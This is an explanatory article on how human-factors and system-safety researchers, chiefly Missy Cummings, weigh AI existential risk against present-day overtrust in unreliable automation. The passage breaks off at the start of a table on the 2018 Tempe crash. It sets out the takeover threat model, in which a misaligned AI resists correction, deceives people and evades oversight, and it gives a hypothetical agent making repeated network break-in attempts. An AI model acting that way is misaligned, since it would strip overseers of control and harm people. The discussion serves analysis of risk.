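# What automation-safety and human-factors experts say about existential risk from AI

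## Who are these experts, and what claims do they dispute?

Human factors, also called ergonomics, is the study of how people perceive, decide and err when working with machines. System safety is the engineering discipline of preventing losses by analysing a whole system, including its people and organisations. Both fields developed around aircraft, weapons and industrial plant, and researchers in both now study artificial intelligence (AI). Some of them reject or play down the claim that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They worry more about unreliable systems already in use and people who trust them too much. Others in the same professions take existential risk seriously.

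Seven researchers from these fields come up often in the debate:

- Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, directs the autonomy and robotics center at George Mason University in Virginia.
- Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, created STAMP, a model that explains accidents as failures to control a system's behaviour.
- Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, applies system safety to AI.
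- Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer with a background in nuclear and other critical systems, has served as chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York.
- Nancy Cooke studies teams of people, AI systems and robots at Arizona State University.
- Peter Hancock studies human performance and trust in machines at the University of Central Florida.
- Paul Salmon, of the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia, uses human-factors methods to analyse whole systems, from road transport to advanced AI.

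### What the two disciplines do

The definition adopted in the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Other Definitions of Human Factors and Ergonomics* covers both a science of how people interact with the rest of a system and a profession that applies the results to design. On the practical side, the US Transportation Research Board explained that engineers can design roads, signs and vehicles, but "they cannot design the road user". Engineers therefore have to find out what road users are like and build accordingly.

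Much of this work is experimental. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Cummings described a study in which her team measured people's brain activity during four hours in a driving simulator. On average, it dropped after about 20 minutes, even though the participants were doing the driving. A carmaker that expects the driver to take over in an emergency is therefore relying on someone whose attention may have drifted long before.

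System safety has a different origin, which Leveson (2003, *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*) traces to the US military after the Second World War. Between 1952 and 1966 the Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft, and 8,547 people died. Pilots got most of the blame, but many flight engineers thought this was too simple. They argued that manufacturers had to design safety into an aircraft, just as they did structural strength.

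The intercontinental ballistic missiles that followed had no pilots, so their explosions could not be blamed on pilot error. Within 18 months of the Atlas F fleet becoming operational, four of its 71 missiles had exploded in their silos. One silo accident of the period began with the counterweights on an elevator. The designers had considered only raising a fuelled missile to the surface for firing, not lowering it again during a test. On the first attempt to lower one, the drive mechanism held until the last five feet, and then the missile dropped and destroyed the silo.

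Aviation engineers had until then relied on "fly–fix–fly", which meant investigating a crash, correcting its cause, and carrying on flying. This works well when designs change slowly. The Defense Department decided that it was too costly for complex new weapons and unacceptable for nuclear ones, where the first accident might be a catastrophe. System-safety engineers therefore try to identify hazards early in a project, before the design is settled, because that is when designers make an estimated 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that affect safety. The Air Force issued its first system-safety specification for missiles in 1962, and a general military standard followed in 1969.

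### Software in the cockpit

In the 1980s and 1990s, computers took over much of the work of flying. On the A-4, the older jet that Cummings flew first, the pilot directly controlled the surfaces that steer the aircraft. The F-18 was "fly-by-wire", meaning that the stick sent signals to a computer, which moved the surfaces. Cummings told *Physics Today* that during her three years on F-18s "one person a month died on average", always because of problems between human and machine. Both the death rate and the single cause are from her own recollection, not Navy statistics.

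Her description of the problem is easier to corroborate. She said pilots could not be sure whether they or the computer had control, or what they should do about it. She told the Carnegie Council (2021) that the deaths of people she knew had inspired her to study the subject formally, and she left the Navy for a doctorate in systems engineering.

Civil aviation had similar trouble. A graph of worldwide aircraft accidents in *Physics Today* shows a long decline since the 1970s, interrupted by a small rise in the 1980s and 1990s. Cummings attributes the rise to new software. The graph alone can't establish this, because it includes accidents of every kind and isn't adjusted for the number of flights. But Leveson also reports higher accident rates on aircraft with fly-by-wire controls and "glass cockpits", which replaced dials with computer screens, and says their pilots made different types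 of errors from before.

One such error is mode confusion, in which the operator misjudges what state the automation is in. An autopilot has many modes, and the same action can have different effects in each. On an early Airbus design, for instance, one knob set either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. A crew that was wrong about the mode could send the aircraft down much faster than intended.

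In 1996 a Federal Aviation Administration team published a pilot's report of a milder case, which MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, reprints. "There are just too many different functions that control airspeed and descent rates," the pilot complained. The captain was busy programming the flight computer, nobody was looking outside, and the aircraft missed its assigned altitude by 1,000 feet.

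Few in either field concluded that aircraft would be better off without computers. In a review of cockpit automation for the US Air Force's Air University, Olson credits automation with improving safety and efficiency. He also describes its drawbacks, which include mode confusion, "automation surprises" (the aircraft does something its crew did not expect), and errors of omission (the crew fails to do something it should have done). He recommends understanding these problems well enough to design better systems.

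### Trust, brittleness and reliability

Cummings distinguishes automation from autonomy, though she says the boundary is not crisp. An automated thermostat follows a fixed rule, turning on the heat when the temperature falls below a set point. An autonomous thermostat would estimate what the owner wants from cues such as the time of day and whether the owner is wearing a sweater. To her, the distinction matters most where uncertainty inside the system can have serious consequences. Someone can correct a thermostat's wrong guess by adjusting the dial, but a car that guesses wrong about whether the object ahead is a pedestrian can kill someone.

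Brittleness is a system's tendency to fail abruptly when conditions differ from those it was trained or designed for. Cummings gave the Carnegie Council the example of a 35 mph speed-limit sign. A little electrical tape, which a human driver might not have noticed, made a Tesla's vision system read the sign as 85.

Overtrust means relying on an automated system more than its performance justifies. Brill (2017), in *How Automation Distrust Leads to Pilot Deaths*, uses a diagram by John Lee and Katrina See that plots people's reliance on a system against how trustworthy it is. When the two match, trust is "calibrated". Relying on a system too much leads to error, and relying on a good system too little makes poor use of it. Brill argues that distrust of automation has led to deaths and cost millions of dollars. Human-factors researchers want reliance to fit performance, which sometimes means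 persuading people to trust a machine more.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, is closely related to overtrust. Training does not remove it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that interface design can contribute to the bias even among pilots. The bias also appears with modern AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for governments, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI system's help. They were less likely to correct the system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably.

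Outsiders most often miss the distinction between reliability and safety. Reliability is how consistently a component does what it is specified to do, while safety depends on how all the components behave together. A car that never starts is unreliable but quite safe as long as it stays in the garage. Conversely, Leveson notes that serious accidents have happened while every component was working exactly as specified. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that employees, too, may do their jobs very reliably in pursuit of production targets and compromise safety in the process.

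Software makes the difference more important. Safety calculations for nuclear plants traditionally assumed that an accident required a disturbance, a failed protection system and a failed barrier, each independent of the others, so engineers could multiply the probabilities. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance (an invented figure), the chance of all three together would be one in a billion. Leveson objects that the assumption of independence does not hold once software replaces physical devices. If one software fault could disable both the protection system and the barrier, the chance in this example would be about one in a million, a thousand times higher, even though each part was as reliable as before. In a passage of her book quoted in Understanding Society's *System safety* (2018), Leveson therefore calls safety "a control problem rather than a reliability problem".

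It is less clear how much Leveson's approach has contributed to safer flying. In *Safety-III*, she says that industries, above all aviation, have used it to cut accident rates significantly. But in her 2003 paper, she attributed the success of commercial aircraft to reliability targets, conservative designs and careful learning from past crashes.

### The claim in dispute

The existential-risk claim is mainly about future AI systems. In its strongest short form, the argument is that developers cannot fully predict what goals an AI model will acquire, because they train it instead of writing out its behaviour rule by rule. Some models may be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals or act in ways their makers and users did not intend. A capable system with such a goal would have reason to resist correction, since it cannot reach the goal if someone switches it off or changes it. If it were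 also good enough at deceiving people, evading oversight and operating on its own, it could gain control that people cannot take back, which is called a takeover scenario. The argument does not depend on the system being conscious or hostile.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a simple experiment that illustrates the first step. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to play well, but in pursuit of a goal nobody had intended. The experiment is not evidence of resistance to correction or loss of control, which are much larger steps.

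The best-known public version of the claim is a one-sentence statement from May 2023 that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders of Meta did not sign. The statement gives no probability or date for extinction and doesn't explain how it would happen, so a person who thought extinction very unlikely could still sign if the stakes seemed high enough.

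The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. For this to happen, the systems would need sufficient capabilities and a propensity to use them harmfully, and people would have to deploy them somewhere with the access and opportunity to do damage. Using evidence from before December 2025, the report judged that existing systems did not have the capabilities, although they were improving. It also found that experts disagree about the future, with some considering human extinction plausible and others considering such outcomes implausible.

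They also set aside "passive" loss of control, a slower possibility in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they stop being in charge. This is closer to the traditional concerns of human factors because it starts with overtrust. The takeover argument is mostly about active loss of control.

### Four sceptical positions

People who dismiss the claim may mean quite different things by it, and evidence against one kind of scepticism can leave another untouched.

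One position is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible. AGI is a hypothetical or emerging AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, although definitions differ on how capable it must be. A more modest view, easily mistaken for this one, is that today's methods will not lead to AGI. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) cites a survey of 475 AI researchers, of whom 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence. Another method might still succeed. Even a proof that AGI is impossible would not quite settle whether AI could take over, because the abilities most relevant to loss of control include deception, planning and evading oversight. A system could conceivably have enough of these while remaining worse than people at many other tasks.

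Another view is that AGI will come, but not for a long time. Brookings, a Washington think tank, took this view in July 2025, when it wrote that AI firms were "not very close" to a system that could threaten humanity. It pointed to disappointing gains in recent models and saw no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as a human technician. Such forecasts quickly become outdated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the length of time AI agents can work autonomously has doubled every seven months on average since 2019, more than tripling each year. Even if the forecast is right, a long delay only helps if people use the time to make the systems safe.

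Someone who expects AGI soon can still think a takeover is unlikely, because very capable systems might not tend to seek control, or because developers might notice and stop those that did. Whether a takeover is likely then depends on how AI systems behave and how well people can supervise them, and a new record on a math or coding test is little evidence about either. People who hold this view for different reasons may also disagree about what to do. Someone who trusts monitoring has a reason to fund more of it, while someone who believes AI systems will never seek control would see that as a waste of money.

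Finally, preventing a takeover may be a poor priority even if one is possible. Of these positions, only this one directly contradicts the 2023 statement, which was about priorities. It depends partly on how likely catastrophe is, which other problems would go without money and attention, and whether anything useful can be done in advance. Brookings argued that policymakers should spend most of their effort on more urgent harms, while conceding that developers must eventually deal with existential risk if they want to build generally intelligent systems. Its case for waiting relied heavily on its belief that such systems were remote, so a sceptic who thinks they are close needs another reason to wait.

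## How does Missy Cummings argue against existential-risk claims?

Cummings doubts that today's methods will produce machines able to outsmart people, and she thinks AI takeover deserves little attention while unreliable AI is already driving cars. In October 2021 she told the Carnegie Council that she had "zero percent of my brain" devoted to worrying about runaway AI. In 2023, however, she called AGI a technology that may one day materialise. She also considers some uses of AI extremely dangerous, above all in weapons.

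### Her career

Cummings earned a mathematics degree at the US Naval Academy in 1988 and served as an officer and pilot until 1999. In a podcast, George Mason University's *Missy Cummings* (2023), she recalled flying A-4 jets in the Philippines, where she played the enemy so that men could practise before deploying. Women could not yet fly in combat. When that changed a few years later, she moved to the F-18.

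The F-18 took off from an aircraft carrier without its pilot's help. Pilots had to show everyone on deck that they were not touching the controls, because a hand on the stick could start oscillations that the aircraft would not recover from. Cummings found this unnerving, and it led her to consider an academic career. She said that by the late 1990s the planes always landed better than the pilots did, and she did not conclude that the computer should be removed.

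She finished a doctorate at the University of Virginia in 2004, spent ten years at MIT, and then ran a laboratory at Duke University before moving to George Mason at the start of 2023. From 2021 to 2023 she was also senior safety adviser to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, where she analysed reports of crashes in cars with their automation switched on.

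She has ties to the military and industry. IHRIM's *Interview with Missy (Mary) Cummings* (2020) lists seats on the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, and on the board of Veoneer, a maker of car-safety technology. The US Office of Naval Research has helped fund her work on AI in weapons, and in 2025 she was advising Palantir, a military AI company, on privacy and civil liberties.

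In George Mason University's podcast *From ChatGPT to Tesla's Autopilot* (2023), Cummings describes her job as making technology work: "It's not to stop tech, it's to help it get better." She says she would fly in an aircraft that her students had programmed but would not get into their self-driving car. The reason is how much uncertainty each machine has to deal with, which is the subject of much of her academic work.

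### The 2021 argument: pattern matching and uncertainty

Cummings gave the technical case for her scepticism in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021). A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people. Her main example is computer vision, which cars use to detect pedestrians and hospitals use to look for tumours.

A vision algorithm needs tens of thousands of pictures to learn to recognise a tiger. It breaks each one into edges, the places where dark meets light, and learns which arrangements of edges go with the label "tiger". Cummings calls this bottom-up reasoning because it starts from raw sensor data. People also reason top-down, using their expectations to fill in what they can't see. When snow covers part of a lane marking, a driver infers where the rest of the line runs, but a vision system may lose the line because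 the edges no longer match its internal model.

Cummings sorts tasks into four levels, extending a scheme by the engineer Jens Rasmussen. Keeping a car in its lane is a skill, and stopping at a stop sign means following a rule. Recognising the sign when a branch hides half of it takes knowledge. Deciding what to do at a junction full of conflicting signs takes expertise. Uncertainty rises with each level. Machine learning can do very well at skills if the sensors are good, but knowledge and expertise require top-down reasoning, which she says machine learning lacks.

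One of her examples is a 2017 collision in Las Vegas between a truck and a driverless shuttle. The truck was backing up very slowly to make room for a turn, and its driver expected the vehicle behind to back up too, as almost any human driver would. The shuttle had no rule for this situation and could not reverse, so it stayed where it was and the truck hit it.

Engineers usually respond to such failures by collecting more examples. Cummings doubts that this can work for long, because every new sensor and every new set of conditions requires more data. She also does not expect much from combining neural networks with older, rule-based AI, since neither can handle much uncertainty. She thinks breakthroughs will require a different approach that can deal with context and causes.

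The rest of the article is about companies that release products too early. NASA rates new technology on a scale of nine "readiness levels". At level 6, a prototype has worked in a "relevant" environment, and at level 7 it has worked in a "realistic" one. Cummings argues that this distinction matters a great deal. She put driverless cars at level 6 because companies had demonstrated them in places like Arizona and California, but the cars still couldn't work reliably in rain or snow. She applied the same reasoning to the Boeing 737 MAX, which people treated as mature because versions of the 737 had flown for more than fifty years. She estimated that the MAX's new control software was only at level 5 or 6.

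In the article she concluded that AI should not operate in safety-critical systems without significant human oversight. In the Carnegie Council interview she went further, criticising some people who expect a "singularity", when AI surpasses human intelligence. They believe that a big enough computer with all the data in the universe could learn every important relationship in it, which she called a deep fallacy. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, and she argued that it can recognise only what matches those weights, whether it has one layer or 2,000. The universe keeps producing new things, so the network will always meet something it cannot recognise. Her real worry was "all the incompetent AI that is out there".

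In that interview she said that such systems could not "ever" reason under uncertainty. That is stronger than anything in the article, where she wrote that this kind of reasoning was out of reach "at least for the foreseeable future". When asked in the same interview about computer vision in cars, though, she said she thought researchers would eventually succeed. Her article gives good reasons to keep immature systems off the road, but it doesn't prove that neural networks have a permanent limit, because it describes only failures of particular systems at a particular time.

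### ChatGPT and hype as a hazard

Two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Cummings said on the George Mason podcast that AI was "artificial and not intelligent", and that language models were dangerous because they were good enough to approximate language. She said that people who paid attention could quickly see how wrong the answers were, but that many would not.

Later in 2023, she and nine other human-factors researchers each wrote answers to the same three questions about AGI. When asked about its main risks, Cummings replied that discussing them was important, but she was "far more concerned" that many people seemed to think AGI was already available or could be within a few years. She compared them to Tesla drivers who climb into the back seat because the car seems able to drive itself, even though the manufacturer tells them to be ready to take over.

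Cummings wrote that ChatGPT is "basically a statistical pattern-matching tool" and that what looks like learning is an adjustment of numerical weights. She considered it an "unquestionably narrow" form of AI. Journalists had nonetheless been alarmed when it produced text about having emotions and wanting to be free. She expected ordinary users to make more dangerous mistakes. Someone who got good advice from ChatGPT about a lotion for an itch might then trust it with a serious medical question, and she thought someone would eventually die that way.

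Cummings argues that hype is itself a hazard. A system performs well in easy conditions, and its maker or the press exaggerates what it can do. People then stop supervising it, and when a situation arises that it can't handle, nobody is ready to step in. According to Cummings, decades of aviation research show that automation only has to look fairly competent before people get bored and hand over authority to it.

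Her podcast host, Gregory Washington, gave an example from his own driving. Washington, an engineer and the president of George Mason University, said his Tesla had braked abruptly for no visible reason about a dozen times. He still switched on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, to get a tissue out of the glove box. Cummings warned him that drivers who reach across the car sometimes knock the steering wheel with a shoulder. She added that people with such systems tend to speed, and he admitted that he did.

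Cummings thinks officials and companies make the same mistake on a larger scale. In her 2021 article she blamed a "fake-it-'til-you-make-it" culture in Silicon Valley for products that reached the public before they were ready. In 2023 she warned that "close enough" AGI was already a significant risk in transport and the military. She wanted researchers to find out how people misjudge such systems, and to work with AI developers on designs that encourage appropriate trust.

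The first part of this argument, that people trust a machine too much after seeing it do well, has plenty of support. It is less clear that warnings about existential risk make the problem worse. Someone who believes a chatbot is already an AGI may well take its medical advice, but a person who expects AGI in five years and thinks it might kill everyone has no obvious reason to trust today's chatbot more, and might trust it less. Cummings groups the two beliefs together and offers no evidence that the second leads to overtrust.

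### Five conclusions from self-driving cars

In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, published in IEEE Spectrum in July 2023, Cummings drew on her time as a regulator to argue that the software in self-driving cars and the language model behind ChatGPT rest on the same principles. Both use statistics to guess what should come next, whether a word or a movement of the steering wheel, and neither understands the situation. She wrote that "a self-driving car can kill you", whereas a language model may give you nonsense.

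She reached five conclusions:

1. Automation moves human error instead of removing it. Programmers' mistakes replace drivers' mistakes, and they are harder to deal with because they can lie hidden in the code.
2. AI fails in ways that are hard to predict. A car may behave differently on the same stretch of road as the angle of the sun changes, and a chatbot may give a different answer if the user reorders the words of a question. Engineers had not anticipated "phantom braking", in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason.
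3. Estimating probabilities is no substitute for judgment under uncertainty. In June 2022 a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise was turning left when its software predicted that an oncoming car would turn too, although that car was going too fast to do so. The taxi stopped in the middle of the junction and the other car hit it.
4. AI needs maintenance, because the world changes after training. In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its software had estimated the position of the rear from the dimensions of a normal bus, and had rejected the correct reading from the car's laser range-finder.
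5. AI affects the whole system around it. When a self-driving car can't resolve a situation it stops, which is sensible for the car but may block a fire engine. One driver got stuck among 20 Cruise vehicles that had lost contact with their operations centre.

Cummings expected language models to have the same trouble whenever the world did not match their training data. But she opposed stopping work on them. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, had published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on the largest AI experiments. Without mentioning the letter, Cummings wrote that calling for a ban or even a pause on AI was "irresponsible". She complained that debates about regulation were influenced too much by the industry, with its conflict of interest, and by "Chicken Littles who claim machines have achieved the ability to outsmart humans".

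The insult fits anyone who thought the AI of 2023 could already outwit humanity, but not people who worry about more capable future systems.

Although Cummings rejected a pause, she supported regulation. She had asked a US Senate committee in 2016 to regulate AI in vehicles, and in IEEE Spectrum she called for much stronger oversight of AI in general. She argued that agencies should define the conditions in which an AI system may operate and issue permits accordingly. Where there are clear safety risks, she wanted agencies to set limits rather than wait for the industry to propose a solution. She thought the main obstacle was that governments employed too few people who understood the technology, and she suggested better pay, scholarships in return for public service, and placing officials in university laboratories.

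### Weapons and nuclear reactors

Two years later Cummings did call for a narrow ban. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), which she presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, she argued that nobody should use generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound, such as ChatGPT) to control, direct or guide a weapon. The ban would last until researchers could model and predict "hallucinations", the fabricated answers these systems sometimes give. She added that the same reasoning applied to any safety-critical system.

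Cummings starts with the uncertainty of war. In 1991 American aircraft bombed an Iraqi plant with a sign in English saying it made baby milk. The United States said the sign was a ruse and the plant made biological weapons, which people still dispute. Whoever decides on such a target must consider what the plant used to make, whether someone could have converted it, and why the sign was in English. This takes expertise, the highest of her four levels, and Cummings argues that generative AI lacks it.

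Hallucinations add more uncertainty. She cites estimated rates of 28.6% for GPT-4 in scientific writing, 58% for ChatGPT in legal analysis, and between 33% and 79% for later OpenAI models. These figures come from very different tests and don't measure how likely a weapon is to go wrong, but they support her complaint that nobody knows how to predict when a model will hallucinate.

Cummings thinks that having a person check the system's decisions would not solve the problem. Weapons move too fast, and an operator who receives a lot of false information under time pressure may give up and do whatever the machine recommends. On the podcast, she told a story about a pilot, whom she calls Spider, who was practising a dogfight with his commanding officer on the way home from a mission. Both aircraft carried live missiles, and Spider had forgotten to switch his to simulation mode. When he got into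 position, his display flashed "shoot" in huge letters, and he did. The missile got within inches of the other jet's tailpipe before it ran out of fuel. A person decided to fire, but the display made it very hard for him to stop and think.

Cummings also compares how long the technologies took to develop. By her count, the US military worked on drones for 30 years before deploying them in 1995. Self-driving cars had four years of military research before companies took over, and generative AI had none. The military tested drones at length and could tolerate early failures, so engineers learned how drones went wrong, whereas generative AI went through little of that stage.

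She doesn't think anyone can eliminate hallucinations, but engineers might meet her condition for lifting the ban by learning when to expect them. For instance, if shadows in tunnels made a car's vision system detect objects that weren't there, the car could turn up its headlights. She also wants physical test ranges where developers can safely expose AI to realistic conditions. These would help with a dilemma she acknowledges, that generative AI is too unreliable to deploy but can't mature without real-world experience.

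The ban would still allow other military uses of AI. In 2021 Cummings said that it could be more ethical to have AI strike a building than a pilot under fire, because the AI would be less likely to make a mistake. She also suggested using AI to detect children near a target and divert the missile. She ruled out letting AI choose to fire at moving targets, probably for the rest of her lifetime.

Cummings has not been entirely consistent about bans. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, February 2026), she called a ban on AI in weapons impractical because the same AI goes into smart-home devices and commercial aircraft. She recommended rigorous testing and governance instead. This is compatible with her own proposed ban if hers covers only generative AI and she objects only to banning all AI from weapons. But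 language models have even more civilian uses than the vision systems she had in mind, so if shared technology makes a ban impractical, hers is impractical too. A better answer would be that governments can prohibit one use of a technology and allow the rest.

Cummings showed little sign of softening by September 2026. When Physics Today asked her about generative AI in automation, she said of putting language models in control of weapons, "There has never been a worse idea." People had also asked her about using them inside nuclear reactors, and her answer was "No, no, no, no, no!" She explained that the uncertainty that makes these models creative also makes them unpredictable.

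None of this contradicts her rejection of the idea of an AI takeover, because a language model that picked the wrong target or mishandled a reactor could kill a great many people without having its own goals or resisting human control. Cummings fears disasters caused by machines that are not good enough for the job, but she does not say that such a disaster could threaten humanity as a whole.

### The argument in steps

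The Geneva paper also contains Cummings's most recent direct statement on existential risk. She wrote that there was "much wailing and gnashing of teeth" about it, and that the arguments depend on the assumptions that AI functions as intended and that it can reach general or even superhuman intelligence. She replied that computer vision is far from functioning as intended and that engineers don't even know all the ways it can fail.

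Together with her earlier work, this suggests the following argument:

1. Today's leading AI systems, in cars and chatbots alike, learn statistical patterns from data.
2. Systems of this kind cannot reason dependably about situations unlike those in their training data.
3. More data and larger networks will not cure this.
4. An AI system would need to reason well in unfamiliar situations to outsmart people and take control.
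5. Therefore, AI of the present kind will not take control.
6. Meanwhile, people trust unreliable systems too much, and some of them die as a result.
7. Therefore, governments should concentrate on testing and regulating the systems that people use now.

Cummings's conclusion depends on an unstated premise about what a takeover would require. That premise is plausible, since people would presumably fight back in ways that no training data covered.

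However, she is wrong that arguments for existential risk presume that AI functions as intended. They presume that it is capable, and the most common version also presumes that it is misaligned, which by definition means it is not functioning as intended. For example, the coin-collecting agent in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* was still good at navigating but had the wrong goal. Evidence that AI often malfunctions therefore counts against a takeover only if the malfunctions make AI less capable.

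Cummings's argument also depends heavily on the word "dependably". In 2021 she said that neural networks could never reason under uncertainty. By 2025 she was saying that generative AI could not "reliably and predictably demonstrate consistent reasoning". This weaker claim is easier to defend and is reason enough to keep a system out of a weapon. But it doesn't rule out a takeover, because a system that fails most of the time may still succeed if it can keep trying. Suppose an AI agent has a 10% chance of breaking into a computer network on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, its chance of getting in at least once in 30 attempts is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. In practice the chance might be much lower, since the same obstacle could defeat every attempt or the defenders might notice the first few. Still, such an agent could be dangerous with a success rate that would make a car useless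 at handling junctions.

Her recommendation to regulate existing systems doesn't depend on any of this, because people can die from trusting a car too much whether or not a later AI system could take over. She would need a further argument for the claim that future systems deserve almost no attention.

### How far does the comparison with cars hold?

Self-driving cars and language models do have much in common. Both learn from examples, and both can respond badly to small changes that a person would ignore. Developers can't list every way either system might fail. *Assured autonomy* (2025), a paper on using generative AI to run operations, cites Cummings's proposed ban and makes a similar distinction. A language model produces a plausible continuation of a text, which works well for drafting and brainstorming. But in scheduling closely linked activities or enforcing a safety rule, a plausible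 answer that breaks the rule is wrong.

One supposed similarity is misleading, because a trained neural network normally performs a fixed calculation. Cummings told Physics Today that neural networks are "nondeterministic by design", which is why a chatbot gives different answers to the same question. That variation comes from a separate step, which picks each word partly at random using the probabilities the language model has calculated. Developers can make the software choose the most probable word every time, which removes most of the variation but not the mistakes. A vision system that mistakes a truck for a tank may do so every time it receives the same image. In her papers on weapons, Cummings plots the risk of AI systems by how unpredictable their output is and how much harm a failure could do, but a perfectly repeatable system can still be unsafe.

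A self-driving car has to act within a fraction of a second and can't take back a collision, but a language model can often write a draft, test it with other software and start again. Cummings notes that researchers disagree about whether generative AI can check its own work, but it doesn't always have to. For example, someone can run a program it wrote to see whether it works. So a weakness that makes AI a bad driver may matter much less when it writes code.

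In another respect, language models are less safe than self-driving cars. A car that can't make sense of its surroundings can stop, which is fairly safe, but a chatbot with no good answer may produce a fluent bad one without warning the user. This supports Cummings's fears about medical advice, although it has little bearing on takeover.

It is harder to judge whether brittleness will persist in later systems. Many of the results in her NeurIPS paper come from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and has since been replaced by much stronger models. One study found that GPT-4 planned successfully in only about 12% of attempts without significant human help. Results like this can justify keeping a particular model out of a weapon, and it is reasonable to ask the makers of a new model to show that it does better. But these results can't show that no later model will do better. That conclusion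 depends on Cummings's claim that the flaw lies in neural networks themselves, and her evidence for this claim is mostly a list of things neural networks had not yet managed to do.

Cummings's own account of drones shows how an unreliable technology can mature. She told the Carnegie Council that after 30 years of problems, engineers knew how drones failed and how to prevent those failures. She would object that drones mostly ran on fixed rules, which are easier to test than neural networks. That is a fair point about how hard it will be to make AI safe, but a system could get much better at planning while its developers still could not predict when it would go wrong.

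According to Cummings, developers of self-driving cars expected their cars to miss some objects and make some bad plans, but they discovered the more troublesome failures, phantom braking and poor responses to other people's unexpected actions, only after putting the cars on public roads. She concludes that nothing can replace real-world testing. But such testing works only if people can survive the failures and correct them, which is why the US Defense Department gave up "fly–fix–fly" for nuclear missiles. Her test ranges would be less help with a system that can deceive its testers than with a weapon that misidentifies tanks.

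## Why do these experts distrust the phrase "operator error"?

Cummings wants developers to learn from real-world failures, but what they learn depends on how they explain each one. The easiest explanation is operator error, meaning that the person at the controls did something wrong. Researchers in human factors and system safety study such mistakes closely, but they object to ending an investigation there, because another person with the same training, equipment and managers may well make the same mistake.

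In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. One is that operator error "is a product of the environment in which it occurs", so reducing it requires changing that environment. He also warns of hindsight bias. An investigator who knows the outcome can easily see what the operator should have done, and may forget to ask what would have seemed sensible at the time.

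*The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises its own field for treating variation in people's behaviour as a liability to eliminate or control through training, procedures, design and automation. Few of those measures would work if people did not adapt to circumstances. Such adaptation is often missing from accident records, because a crew that improvises its way out of trouble may leave no accident to investigate. In 2010 the crew of an Airbus flying from Singapore to Sydney landed safely after a major engine failure, even though, as Cummings told Physics Today, the cockpit sounded "like a Las Vegas showroom" because nobody had coordinated the alarms.

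### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can make an operator's job harder. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where computers were taking over routine control and people stayed to handle anything abnormal.

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible. But designers make mistakes too, and the operator still has to do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, often the hardest ones, and the designer may have given little thought to helping anyone do them.

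Meanwhile, the operator gets out of practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge pointed out that an expert who has spent years watching a computer may have become a novice again. Yet if the expert has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, and the job then requires more skill than usual, as well as knowledge of what the process has been doing. Operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking the controls to get a feel for this, but someone responding to an alarm may have only seconds.

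Bainbridge, citing experiments from 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Alarms help, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. Some plants made operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge thought the more serious irony was that a company installs a computer because it can do the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. She called this "an impossible task". The computer may take more factors into account, and work faster, than anyone can follow, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company automated the decisions because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear why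 that judgment should be good enough to check them.

Bainbridge suggested some remedies. Operators could control the plant by hand for part of each shift or practise on simulators, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because one that compensates for a fault can hide it until the fault is out of control. The most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get the least practice. If a failure would develop within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If engineers cannot make that response reliable, she concluded, "the process should not be built if the costs of failure are unacceptable".

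### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the software, and to take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and cameras. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

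| Seconds before impact | The software | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
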